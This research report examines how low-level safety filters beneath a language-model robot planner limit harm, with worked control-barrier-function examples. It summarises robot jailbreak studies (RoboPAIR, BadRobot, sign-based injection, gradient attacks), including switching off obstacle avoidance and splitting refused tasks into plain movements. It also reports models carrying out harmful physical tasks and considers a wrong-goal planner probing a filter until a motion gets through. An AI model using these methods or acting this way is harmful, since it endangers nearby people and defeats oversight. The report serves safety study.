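# How far low-level safety layers limit the harm a robot can do when its language-driven planner goes wrong

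## The layers between a spoken command and a moving robot

A robot that follows spoken instructions runs several layers of programs. The top program, usually a language model or a vision-language model that takes camera images as well as text, turns a request and a view of the scene into steps. Programs below it turn the steps into paths through space, and the paths into commands for individual motors. Lower in the stack, engineers add mechanisms that limit the robot's position, speed or force, or keep it a set distance from people, regardless of the commands from the programs above. In this report, the *planner* is the top program, and a *low-level safety layer* is any such mechanism beneath it.

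Older industrial robots had no planner. *AI robots can go rogue* (Fazl Barez, 2026) describes how engineers wrote a fixed program, locked the machine in a metal cage and let it repeat the task. Safety standards developed around that practice, because when an arm's path is known, a cage or a laser tripwire can limit the risk. Engineers can't map the path in advance when a planner chooses the robot's actions for a room that nobody described beforehand. The planner need not be a model built for robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra outperformed purpose-trained control models on many robot benchmarks in an early evaluation, with no fine-tuning for the tasks. Engineers can still fix and check the lower layers, but how far those layers protect people when the planner goes wrong depends on what input each one receives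 and what it can change.

### From "bring me the kettle" to the motors

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "bring me the kettle" to a one-armed robot on a wheeled base, and the kettle has just boiled.

The planner receives the words, the camera images and perhaps a record of earlier conversations, and returns more words or calls to other software. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a vision-language model called the orchestrator splits a request into simpler steps, passes each step to a second model and judges from the camera images when to move on. For the kettle, the steps might be to find it, grasp the handle, carry it to the person and set it down. The planner therefore controls which object the robot fetches, in what order it acts and who receives the result. It may have much less control over how the robot moves. When Boston Dynamics connected a Gemini model to its four-legged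 robot Spot in *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, the model could call a "pickup" command but could use only the commands that the company exposes to outside software. Spot's own programs did the walking and grasping.

The next layer down is either a skill library, which holds ready-made routines such as "go to this place" or "grab this object", or a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single model that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. DeepMind's VLA receives the orchestrator's instruction for the current step and outputs a stream of numbers that describe movement. It can change how the hand approaches the handle and how fast the arm lifts.

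Some robots skip this level. Grid Robotics describes systems in which the planner sends motion targets straight to the controller, and others in which it writes a short program that takes the place of a skill. A tested skill library therefore offers no protection in a stack where the planner can bypass it.

The motion controller receives targets, such as a position and angle for the hand, along with joint measurements, and computes what each motor must do to follow the targets while keeping the robot upright. It typically runs between 50 and 1,000 times a second, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, while a large general-purpose model used as the planner may take several seconds to tens of seconds per decision. A robot rolling at one metre per second covers ten metres during a ten-second decision. If a child runs into the kitchen, something below or beside the planner has to stop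 the robot. Grid Robotics puts a fast event monitor there, which can trigger a stop by preset rules without waiting for the planner.

A safety filter is software that checks each motion command and changes it as little as needed to keep the robot within set limits. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide it into three parts: a monitor that tests the proposed command, a fallback behaviour that keeps the robot safe, and a rule for overriding the command when the test fails. If an arm is swinging a kettle at full speed towards a wall two centimetres away, no braking can prevent the collision. The filter therefore has to act while the robot is still in its *safe set*, the states from which it can stay within its limits for all later time. Filters of this kind already run under language-driven planners. Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues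 (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, built one into the navigation layer beneath a VLA planner on humanoid and four-legged robots, and proved that it avoids collisions under their stated assumptions.

The safety-rated controller is the last layer before the motors. Its maker has certified its hardware and software to carry out safety functions, such as a stop, with a stated low rate of dangerous failure. It receives little more than joint readings and signals from safety devices. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists among the controller's functions limits on joint position and joint speed, and "safety planes", which act as invisible walls for the tool and, if the installer chooses, the elbow. The controller can stop the robot but does not correct a bad path. When a joint exceeds its speed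 limit, Universal Robots' *e-Series Functional Safety* (2018) prescribes a Category 0 stop, which cuts power to the drives at once.

The same manufacturer warns that its safety system does not monitor how the gripper or tool functions. Safety planes can keep the gripper out of a region of the kitchen, but the system does not monitor whether the gripper holds on to the kettle of boiling water or drops it on someone's foot.

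### Three ways a planner goes wrong

Somebody may *jailbreak* the planner, which means finding wording that gets a model to do things it was trained or instructed to refuse. Barez and his colleagues did this to several robots using only text, by presenting dangerous requests as dialogue for a film. In the kitchen, a malicious guest might talk the robot into emptying the kettle over a sleeping person.

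The planner may instead be *mistaken about the command*. It might fetch a pan of hot oil because the pan is where the kettle usually stands, or take "me" to mean the toddler instead of the adult who spoke. The Gemini Robotics team measured errors of this sort on long tasks, counting wrong plans and wrong instructions separately from failed movements. The rate of planning failures was 25.5% when the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash directed the robot and 9% with the team's specialised planner. Failed movements fell from 13% to 9%. These figures are from 2025 and count botched tasks, very few of which would hurt anyone. Google says its newer *Gemini Robotics ER 2* is better than version 1.6 at directing other tools, so the current rate is probably lower.

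Finally, a planner may *pursue a wrong goal*, choosing actions that serve some outcome other than the one the person wants, even though it has understood the request and nobody has tricked it. For example, a planner whose training rewarded finished deliveries above everything else might keep carrying the kettle forward to finish the delivery after the person has raised a hand to say stop.

When a robot tilts a kettle over somebody's lap, it can be impossible to tell from the outside whether the cause is a malicious guest, a misheard pronoun or a badly trained objective, because the kettle follows the same path in each case. Faults can also enter below the planner. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on hijacked robots, gives the example of a translating layer that turns a vague plan into a more powerful action than the plan called for.

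*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety filter as a function that takes the machine's state and the main controller's proposed command, and returns the command the machine carries out. The reason for the proposed command is not an input, so the same command in the same state always produces the same output, whatever the reason behind it. A designer can therefore make the filter work against jailbreaks without predicting them, by ensuring that it has a safe response to every possible command.

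Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the point with an aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system acted because it computed that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, without diagnosing the pilot, so it would have done the same for a pilot who was confused or suicidal.

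The formal guarantee covers "every task policy", according to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), provided that the robot starts in a state that its designers have certified. But the filter still depends on the rest of the system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a working filter needs: fresh estimates of the robot's state with justified error bounds, a corrective action that the robot can physically perform, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. If the filter locates people with the same camera model that the planner uses, one perception error can corrupt both. However, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calls refusing to trust any learned component a "zero-confidence" view and judges it much too conservative for robots that need learned perception to do their task, as nearly any robot does when it has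 to find a kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Limits on motion and judgements of meaning

Every low-level layer described so far works with position, speed, force and distance, which instruments can measure or estimate. By the time a command reaches the safety filter, it has usually been reduced to a set of numbers for the joints. These numbers do not show that the object is a kettle, who will receive it or why.

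Barez uses a kettle to show why the loss matters. Pouring boiling water involves the same tilt, flow rate and trajectory whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a limit on tilt strict enough to protect the child would also stop the robot from making tea. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), Kim, Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction in general terms between *action safety*, which covers collisions, joint limits and contact forces, and *decision safety*, which covers whether the behaviour is appropriate given the objects and the situation. Their example is a robot handing someone a knife, where a physical filter cannot infer that the handover is dangerous. They add that software that reasons about meaning, in turn, lacks the real-time enforcement needed to prevent a collision.

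Motion limits can prevent some harms that depend on context. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) gives the example of a robot told to walk forward, which is harmless in an empty corridor and harmful if a person stands in the way. The only context needed here is the distance to the person, so a layer that reads this from a sensor and enforces a minimum can stop the robot without understanding the situation. Pouring into a mug is harder to make safe this way because the mug and a hand may be only a few centimetres apart, and the layer would have to recognise which one is under the spout.

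Researchers draw different lessons from this. Barez wants safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such a zone would prevent the scald, but it would also stop the robot from ever handing anyone the kettle. A useful household robot therefore needs an exception, and deciding whether a given handover deserves one again requires judging meaning. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an account of a paper that Barez co-wrote, his co-author Hamed Hassani argues that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end" and has to run through the whole system. The two positions are compatible, but Hassani's loses the main advantage of Barez's, which is independence from the AI being right, because a check on meaning is usually another language model and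 can fail in the same ways as the planner.

### Four conditions for protection

A low-level layer protects a person from a faulty planner only if four conditions all hold. The rest of this report examines them in turn.

1. The harm shows up as a broken limit. An arm that swings the kettle into someone's face exceeds a speed or distance limit on the way. A slow, steady pour onto a hand may exceed none.

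2. The limit is tight enough to prevent injury. Some robots that share a workspace with people use power and force limiting, a mode that permits contact with a person but keeps force and pressure below set values. Values that make a nudge from an empty gripper tolerable may be far too loose for a gripper that holds a litre of boiling water.

3. The planner cannot alter the layer. Kim and colleagues require that every command pass through the safety mechanism before it reaches the motors, with no way around. A planner that writes and runs its own code puts this requirement under strain if the robot stores its speed limit as a setting that the same code can edit.

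4. People leave the layer switched on. A robot that freezes with the kettle in mid-air whenever somebody walks past is annoying, and its owner, or a technician under pressure to keep it working, has a reason to widen the limits or bypass them.

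## Jailbreaks, misread commands and wrong goals: what reaches the motors

A faulty planner can hurt someone only if its output reaches the motors, and not all researchers who attack robots check that it does. Some count a dangerous written plan as a success, others count code that the robot could run, and a few wait until the robot moves. A low-level safety layer acts only on commands it receives, so an attack that ends with a written plan does not test the layer.

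### RoboPAIR and its seven tasks

The best-known attack is RoboPAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks automatically. Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built it for their 2024 paper *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. One language model drafts a request, and the robot's planner answers it. A second model scores the answer for harm, and a third scores whether the robot could run the commands in it. The first model then revises the request using both scores, for up to ten rounds.

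The team attacked three systems, with seven harmful tasks for each and five trials per task. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on every system. Direct requests for the same things succeeded in 5, 1 and 3 trials. But a success meant something different on each system.

Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA, takes a short video of a road and a text prompt. The researchers got it to write plans for driving into pedestrians, off a bridge or through a red light. No vehicle was involved. Its plan for entering a fenced-off construction zone was to turn left, speed up and stay there.

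The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, was a physical robot directed by a GPT-4o planner. The planner could act only by calling a fixed set of functions, and it could not adjust the sensors or change the underlying mapping and control software. In the published examples, these functions send the robot to a place, map or inspect something, or return an answer. None of them pushes an object or sets a speed. When the attack asked it to ram a person, the Jackal drove to the person's location and then returned a message saying it was driving at them really fast. When the attack asked it to topple a shelf, it went to the shelf, learned that a slight push would tip it, and said it would knock it over. Neither transcript shows any contact. Two human experts checked the results, and other trials may have gone further, but on this evidence the Jackal's score mostly shows that the planner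 agreed to the request and sent the robot to the target.

The Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree, physically carried out the code that its planner wrote, and the researchers counted a trial as a success only if the robot did what they had asked. They found the jailbreaks offline and then read them aloud into the robot's phone app. Unitree gives the planner 24 functions for actions such as walking a metre, sitting down or taking a picture. The researchers could not add any, but combinations of the existing functions achieved every task on the list. One function switches off the robot's obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the planner to call it before walking, and the Go2 then collided with whatever stood in its path.

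A cruder method worked almost as well. After the Go2 refused a harmful request, the researchers asked again, describing only the movements and not their purpose, and the robot obeyed in 34 of 35 trials. It is hard to say what the planner should have done differently with the second request alone, since a robot dog should accept ordinary commands such as walking a metre and sitting down.

Robey and colleagues' task list gives a rough idea of what safety layers could have caught, though they did not set out to test them. They gave the Jackal and the Go2 the same seven tasks.

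| Task | What the robot has to do | Limit on motion that it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a person | Drive or walk into someone | Minimum distance, or contact force |
| Enter a keep-out zone | Cross a boundary | Position, if an installer has programmed the boundary |
| Topple shelves onto a person | Push against the shelves | Contact, but only if the layer forbids touching the shelves |
| Deliver or place a bomb | Go to a spot and stop, or only choose one | None |
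| Block an emergency exit | Go to the door and stay there | None |
| Search for weapons | Look around and report | None |
| Watch people covertly | Keep out of sight, look and describe them | None |

So at most three of the seven tasks would have run into a limit on motion. The other four account for 40 of RoboPAIR's 70 successes on the two robots. The researchers chose the tasks, so the proportion does not predict what real attackers would ask for, but it does show that a harmful task can require little violence from the robot itself. The paper points out that an order to deliver a bomb is harmful only if the robot is carrying one.

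### Agreeing to a harmful request and carrying it out

A robot's planner can refuse a harmful request in words while issuing the actions to carry it out. *BadRobot* (2024) examined planners that return a reply and a list of actions in one structured message, and found the actions easier to corrupt than the reply. A person in the room might therefore hear a refusal as the arm started to move. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, list two other methods from the same work: giving the robot a new role, and rephrasing a harmful request so that it sounds ordinary. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the BadRobot team attacked the planner and tried the attacks on physical robots as well as in simulation.

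A planner can also agree to do harm and then botch the plan. In *POEX*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote 150 harmful tasks for a robot arm, such as breaking a vase or stabbing a person, and gave them to 20 language models acting as planners. They scored each answer on whether the model accepted the task and whether its plan would have worked. Under the default instructions that robot frameworks supply, the models accepted around 90% of the tasks on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 73% and produced a workable harmful plan for 57%. Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, accepted 94% and produced one for 48%. The plans that failed substituted something harmless, put steps in the wrong order or got a location wrong.

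Jailbreaks borrowed from chatbots often fail to produce plans that a robot can run. One of them appends an optimised string of text to the request. On a model called Ministral-8B, it scored 100% by the usual chatbot measure, even with safety rules in the planner's instructions, but only 55% of the tasks ended in a harmful plan that would have run. Lu and colleagues hypothesise that remaining effects of safety training confuse the model's planning. PAIR, the chatbot attack from which RoboPAIR was developed, succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on the Jackal, largely because its answers misused the robot's functions.

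A safety case can't rely on jailbroken planners producing unworkable plans, because attackers can optimise for plans that work. RoboPAIR added robot-specific instructions and a check that the commands exist. Lu and colleagues built an attack that searches for text that makes the model both agree to a task and produce a workable plan. Across three open models, the attack got 70% of the tasks accepted and 60% into executable form. They also ran it on a physical Franka arm and a Unitree G1 humanoid.

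A simple defence is to write safety rules into the planner's standing instructions. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo with these rules accepted 9% of the harmful tasks, down from 97%, and still completed 95% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o refused every harmful task, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 97% to 14%. Gemini 2.0 Flash still accepted 69% of the harmful tasks. The rules worked better against blows and breakages than against chemical harm, which takes longer to unfold. Limits on force or distance can also stop blows, so in this test the instructions helped most where a low-level layer would already have been some use.

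### Attacks on motion models and attacks through signs

All of these attacks target how the planner interprets a request. Taheri and colleagues describe one that targets the motion outputs directly. The attackers use a VLA's own gradients to search for text that drives those outputs to values they choose. The text does not have to mention harm, so it can pass a check on the wording. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's internals, which makes openly published models the natural target.

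Of all the attacks on the models themselves, those that control the robot's motion commands come closest to the motors, and they are also the ones a low-level safety layer can best contain. A working safety filter checks these commands and keeps the arm within its safe set, but the attacker can still move it anywhere in that set.

*JailWAM* (2026) applies jailbreaks to world action models, another type of model that outputs robot motion. The method draws each proposed motion as a trajectory, screens the drawings for risk and runs the riskiest motions in simulation. It examines trajectories because a robot can collide hard or oscillate before reaching a result that appears normal, and a test that scores only the finished task would miss both. Limits on speed and force directly address these kinds of faults.

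An attacker may be able to redirect a robot without speaking to it. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes attacks that put written instructions on a wall or another surface, where the robot's model reads them through its camera and mistakes them for a legitimate task. The same trick can make a robot abandon the job it was doing. The sign only has to be in view, whereas BadRobot needed a long spoken exchange with the robot.

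One countermeasure is to have a second model compare the robot's plan with the person's original command. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, reports that this substantially reduces attacks that use text in the scene. Misleading text shown beside camera images already sways models that judge a robot's progress, but the review found no study that tests such models against writing in the scene itself. This gap matters for robots such as Google DeepMind's, where a model decides from camera images whether a step is finished. If a sign misleads that model into registering the kettle as already on its stand, the robot starts the next step with the kettle still in its gripper.

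### Newer planners and plain requests

The 2024 attacks succeeded against models that are now old, but newer models are still vulnerable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that RoboPAIR succeeded 81% of the time against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, Google's planner for robots, when no guardrail checked the meaning of its instructions or plans. The original test, where the rate was 100%, used different tasks, so the drop doesn't measure progress.

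Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found that current models often take harmful actions without a jailbreak. They set up five scenes in front of a two-armed robot and gave it short, plain instructions. One instruction led to stabbing a baby doll that lay beside a loaf of bread. The others were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, drop a lithium power bank into a pot of water, and pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied only how each model could act.

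The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text for instructions. Refusals fell to 25% when they wrote code for the robot in simulation, and to 19% when they looked through the cameras and set the gripper's position themselves. On the physical robot, six models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they set gripper positions. Three of those models also controlled the robot by setting joint angles, and refused 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol 76% of them, but neither refused any of their 201 physical trials.

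When the researchers told the models in text that they controlled a robot, and listed the objects on the table, the models refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples. With the same list and control of the simulated gripper, they never refused, so missing information does not explain the drop in refusals. The transcripts suggest several causes. Some models misidentified the object, and GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as human-shaped. Others identified the object but did not reason any further. Claude Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 trials and attempted the pour in 18 of those 21. In the 174 burner trials where a model complied, none mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raise these dangers when asked in text. The models also seemed to check for danger once, at the start, since only 12 of 214 refusals came mid-task.

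The exact percentages are uncertain because each task had a single wording, the groups were small, and a language model labelled the simulated runs. Sun and colleagues also counted refusals rather than damage, so an arm that tried a task and failed counts as compliance. They note that models tend to behave better when they detect a test, so refusals may be even rarer outside the laboratory.

In the physical trials, these planners sent gripper positions or joint angles almost directly to the motion controller, with no skill library in between. The trials included no safety layer, but one probably would not have changed much. Four of the five scenes need only a gentle grasp and a careful placement or pour, well within any sensible limit on speed or force. The doll scene is less clear, but a robot allowed to cut the loaf beside the doll is already allowed to push a knife into something soft.

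### Dangerous plans with no attacker

In the RoboHarm scenes from Sun's team, the instruction itself is the problem. A planner can also turn a harmless instruction into a dangerous plan by missing something in the situation. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested this with 12,279 planning tasks. In one, a person tells the robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot could put it on the table or in a drawer, but on the table it would be within the child's reach. The researchers attached each danger to an action as a condition, so that "place the knife on the table" counts as dangerous only when a child is near. A program could then check every plan without a human or a language model as judge. The planners never saw these conditions and had to infer the danger from the scene.

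The best planner of the 23 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans on just over 28%. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting was the safest, yet nearly one in five of its working plans still triggered a danger. No robot carried out any of the plans. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

What the study found about scale is more likely to last than the ranking. Among 18 open models, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of tasks with a working plan rose from 0.4% to 99.3%. The share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, only moved between 38% and 57%. Zhang's team found that the rate of plans that were both working and safe, *S*, is very close to the product of the two:

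*S* ≈ *F* × *SI*

Here *F* is the rate of working plans and *SI* is the rate of avoiding danger, so the rate of working but dangerous plans is about *F* × (1 − *SI*). If a model avoids danger half the time and can plan half of its tasks, about a quarter of all tasks end in a dangerous plan that the robot could execute. If it learns to plan every task and its caution stays the same, that share rises to half. The planning failures that spoiled so many jailbreaks in 2024 also protect people from honest mistakes, and larger models have fewer of these failures.

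Three proprietary models with extended reasoning were exceptions to the flat trend, avoiding danger in 71% to 81% of tasks. But the open reasoning models did no better than the rest, and Zhang's team could not tell which part of the proprietary training made the difference.

Few of the dangers they describe involve a violent motion. In another task, a cleaning robot pours solution onto a rag instead of spraying the television, and the wet rag may drip onto the screen. In the knife example, the child would be hurt some time after the gripper had let go, when the robot might be in another room.

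Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models, each acting as the planner of a hospital robot in a simulated patient room. They gave the models 270 harmful instructions, such as handing one patient another patient's medicine or ignoring an emergency alarm. The study therefore measures whether models obey harmful commands, not whether they misread commands. On average, 54.4% of responses violated a principle of medical ethics. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, and further training on medical text brought no significant overall improvement. GPT-5.4 judged the responses, and the researchers spot-checked its judgments in 45 cases.

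The models refused openly destructive orders more readily than plausible ones, such as adjusting a device or delaying a response to an emergency. Lu's safety rules showed a similar tilt towards blatant harm. This makes planners and low-level layers less able to compensate for each other's failures. Pushing a patient out of bed takes force, which a low-level layer can limit, but a planner is already comparatively likely to refuse that order. Planners are more likely to obey an order to ignore an alarm, which involves no motion for the layer to limit.

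How often a lower layer has to step in also depends on which language model does the planning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ROSClaw, a system that checks each action against a configurable safety envelope before the robot carries it out. When its developers swapped one language model for another, the rate of proposed actions outside the envelope differed by a factor of up to 4.8. An owner who updates the planner may therefore change how often the safety layer has to intervene, even if the layer itself stays the same.

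### Wrong goals

There is very little evidence from physical robots about planners that pursue a wrong goal. The closest case in the experiments above comes from Sun's study, where GPT-5.6 Sol recognised what the doll was in three attempts but still carried out the stabbing. During one attempt it continued so that nobody could mistake the stab for anything else. In text, given the same list of objects, it had refused every time. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model's values failed to carry over from text to action, but they acknowledge that stabbing a doll is not in itself violence. A person had also asked for the stabbing, so the model was following a bad order, unlike the delivery robot that keeps coming with the kettle after somebody has raised a hand to stop it.

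The jailbroken Jackal provides another small piece of evidence. When the researchers asked it to find weapons, it added, without being asked, that ordinary desks and chairs could be used to bludgeon people. That went beyond the request, but a person had again set the goal. Neither team gave a planner a long task, left it alone and checked whether it worked towards something nobody had requested. Robey and colleagues judged in 2024 that their three systems lacked the awareness and reasoning to carry out harmful actions without targeted prompting. Those systems used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a small driving model, so the judgement can't be assumed to hold for the planners of 2026.

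If the filter keeps blocking a planner with a wrong goal, the planner could go on proposing other motions, each within the limits, until one achieves that goal. This could strain the lower layers in a way that a single jailbreak does not, since RoboPAIR's attacker stops once it has a working request. It is not known how often a planner on a real robot would do this, and neither the jailbreak trials nor Sun's five scenes were designed to measure it.

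## How a safety filter overrides a planner it does not trust

Control engineers work out which states the robot can recover from, then build a filter that lets through only commands that keep the robot in those states. Because the filter applies this rule to every command, it can guarantee that the robot stays recoverable under any planner, even a hostile one. Testing the filter on a sample of commands would prove little, since a planner that keeps proposing new motions until one gets through could try thousands in an hour.

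### The safe set of a robot driving at a person

Suppose a wheeled robot drives at speed *v* straight toward a person who is standing still a distance *d* away. The robot can brake at *b* = 2 m/s², and its designers want it to stay at least 0.5 m from the person.

A filter that only checked whether *d* was above 0.5 m would react too late. At 2 m/s the robot needs a metre to stop, so if a person is one metre away, the robot passes the check but reaches the person even if it brakes immediately. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, therefore distinguish the states that currently break no rule from the safe set, which is usually smaller.

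To find the robot's safe set, subtract its braking distance as well as the margin:

*h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/(2*b*)

Here *h* is the room the robot would have to spare if it braked fully from now on, and the safe set contains every state where *h* is zero or more. At 1 m/s the robot needs 0.25 m to stop, so *h* reaches zero when the person is 0.75 m away. At 2 m/s it needs 1 m to stop, so *h* reaches zero at 1.5 m. At those distances only full braking keeps the robot in the safe set, so the filter has to brake fully whatever the planner proposes.

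Engineers can build *h* in the same way for other machines. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) starts from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and sets *h* to the smallest clearance the robot would have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the wheeled robot, the clearance is smallest when it comes to rest, which gives the formula above. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, the manoeuvre is always an allowed command inside the safe set, so the filter always has at least one command it can allow there.

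A safe set can be correct but useless. Hsu and his co-authors point out that a robot standing still and touching nothing is in a safe set, and can stay there by never moving. Designers therefore want the *maximal* safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can stay safe. For a robot that can only drive in a straight line, the formula above gives exactly this set. If the robot could also swerve, its maximal safe set would be larger, and a filter that used only braking would be stricter than necessary.

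### From the safe set to the nearest allowed command

The filter also needs a rule that separates allowed commands from forbidden ones. A *control barrier function* is an *h* for which, in every state, the robot has at least one command that satisfies this condition:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and rises as *h* rises. When the robot is far from the person, *h* is large and the condition lets *h* fall quickly. As the robot gets closer, the maximum rate shrinks, and at the edge of the safe set *h* may not fall at all. Ames and his co-authors proved that any controller that always meets this condition, and whose output doesn't jump abruptly, keeps the machine in its safe set.

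In the example, let *a* be the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Then *h* changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*). With the simplest choice, *α*(*h*) = *h*, the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(*h*/*v* − 1)

The filter computes this limit many times a second and solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the planner's that meets the condition. When the command is a single number, the answer is the smaller of the planner's value and the limit. The table shows the result in m/s² at a speed of 1 m/s, for a planner that commands acceleration and for one that commands gentle braking.

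| Distance to the person | *h* | Highest allowed acceleration | Filter's output if the planner proposes +1 | Filter's output if the planner proposes −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.25 m | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.75 m | 1.00 m | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.25 m | 0.50 m | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 m | 0 m | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The guarantee follows in four steps.

1. The robot starts in the safe set.
2. In every state in the set, the robot can physically carry out at least one command that meets the condition.
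3. The filter sends only such commands to the motors.
4. Every such command keeps the robot in the set, so step 2 applies again at the next moment.

None of the steps depends on the planner. Its proposal only affects which allowed command the filter picks, so a hostile planner can at most cause the worst allowed command every time, and the robot still stays in the safe set. Hsu and colleagues show more generally that there is a perfect filter that changes a command only if the command would take the robot out of the maximal safe set at the next step. With such a filter, engineers can design the planner for the task alone.

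*α* determines how early the filter intervenes. With *α*(*h*) = *h*, the filter stops the robot from holding 1 m/s once it is closer than 1.75 m. With *α*(*h*) = 10*h*, it doesn't slow the robot from that speed until 0.85 m, and then brakes much harder. Both settings keep the robot out of the margin, so the choice is mostly between smoother braking and more freedom for the planner.

### Taking over only at the boundary

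A *reachability filter* intervenes only at the last moment. Before the robot runs, its designers calculate a value for every state that expresses how close the robot would come to failure if it did everything possible to avoid it under the worst conditions the model permits. As long as the value is positive, the filter passes every command unchanged. At the boundary of the safe set, it switches to an emergency controller from the same calculation. The robot in the example would drive at 1 m/s until it was 0.75 m from the person and then brake as hard as it could.

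This kind of filter interferes least, but the value is hard to compute for complicated machines, a problem that *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes for safety filters in general. The wheeled robot has only two numbers to track, while an arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with 50 points for each of the 14 numbers would have about 6 × 10²³ entries. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the value instead, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) counts this among the main advances of the past two decades. The approximation weakens the guarantee because a network can be wrong about some states, and Hsu and his co-authors warn that data-driven methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees.

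The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses the same kind of handover. A Simplex system runs a complex controller that has not been fully verified alongside a simple, verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover it. Engineers only have to verify the simple controller and the monitor, so they can replace the complex controller as often as they like, which suits a robot whose language model changes every few months.

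According to *Physical AI*, switching requires a justified recoverable region, enough lead time for sensing and switching delays, and a rule for returning control without endless switching. In the simple example, a robot that takes 0.2 seconds to notice and react travels another 0.4 m at 2 m/s, so the handover has to happen at 1.9 m instead of 1.5 m. Without a sensible rule for returning control, a hostile planner could make the robot repeatedly speed up and brake hard while staying in its safe set.

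### Keeping a backup plan ready

At every control step, a *predictive filter* searches for a short plan that starts as close as possible to the planner's command and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still clear of the person. If the search succeeds, the filter sends the plan's first command to the motors and stores the rest. If the search fails at the next step, the filter carries out the stored plan, so the robot always has a way to reach a safe state.

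Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the robot is 0.9 m from the person, approaching at 1 m/s. The planner proposes holding that speed. After a tenth of a second the robot would be at 0.8 m, and full braking from there would stop it at 0.55 m. The filter accepts the command and stores full braking as its backup plan. At 0.8 m the planner proposes the same speed again. The robot would then reach 0.7 m, and full braking would stop it at 0.45 m, inside the margin. The filter rejects the command and picks the nearest acceptable one, which is to brake at just under 1 m/s². If it can't compute this command in time, it uses the backup plan.

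The quality of the backup manoeuvre limits what the planner can do. The thesis *Applied Safety Critical Control* shows that a filter can get the information it needs by simulating this manoeuvre over a limited time, and relates the manoeuvre's quality to how conservative the filter becomes. If the robot's backup were to brake at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it would have to start at 1 m when driving at 1 m/s, and at 2.5 m when driving at 2 m/s.

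Predictive filters are also sensitive to model errors. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the assumptions can make such a filter fail. For example, a gust or a slippery patch can put the robot in a state from which no valid plan exists. The paper adds a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, which steers the system back to states where the original filter works. The method was demonstrated on numerical examples, not on a robot.

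### What the guarantee assumes

All of these guarantees assume that the model of the robot's motion is correct, that the robot can brake as hard as modeled, that the model includes every hazard, and that the robot's estimate of the scene is right.

Errors in the filter's assumptions can lead to a collision. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, a robot that drives at 2 m/s and starts braking 1.5 m from a person hits them at 1 m/s. The example also assumes that the person stands still. If the person walks at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s towards a robot driving at 1 m/s, the two collide while the robot is still moving at about 0.25 m/s, even if it starts braking at 0.75 m as the filter requires. How much the contact hurts depends on force and pressure, which other layers limit.

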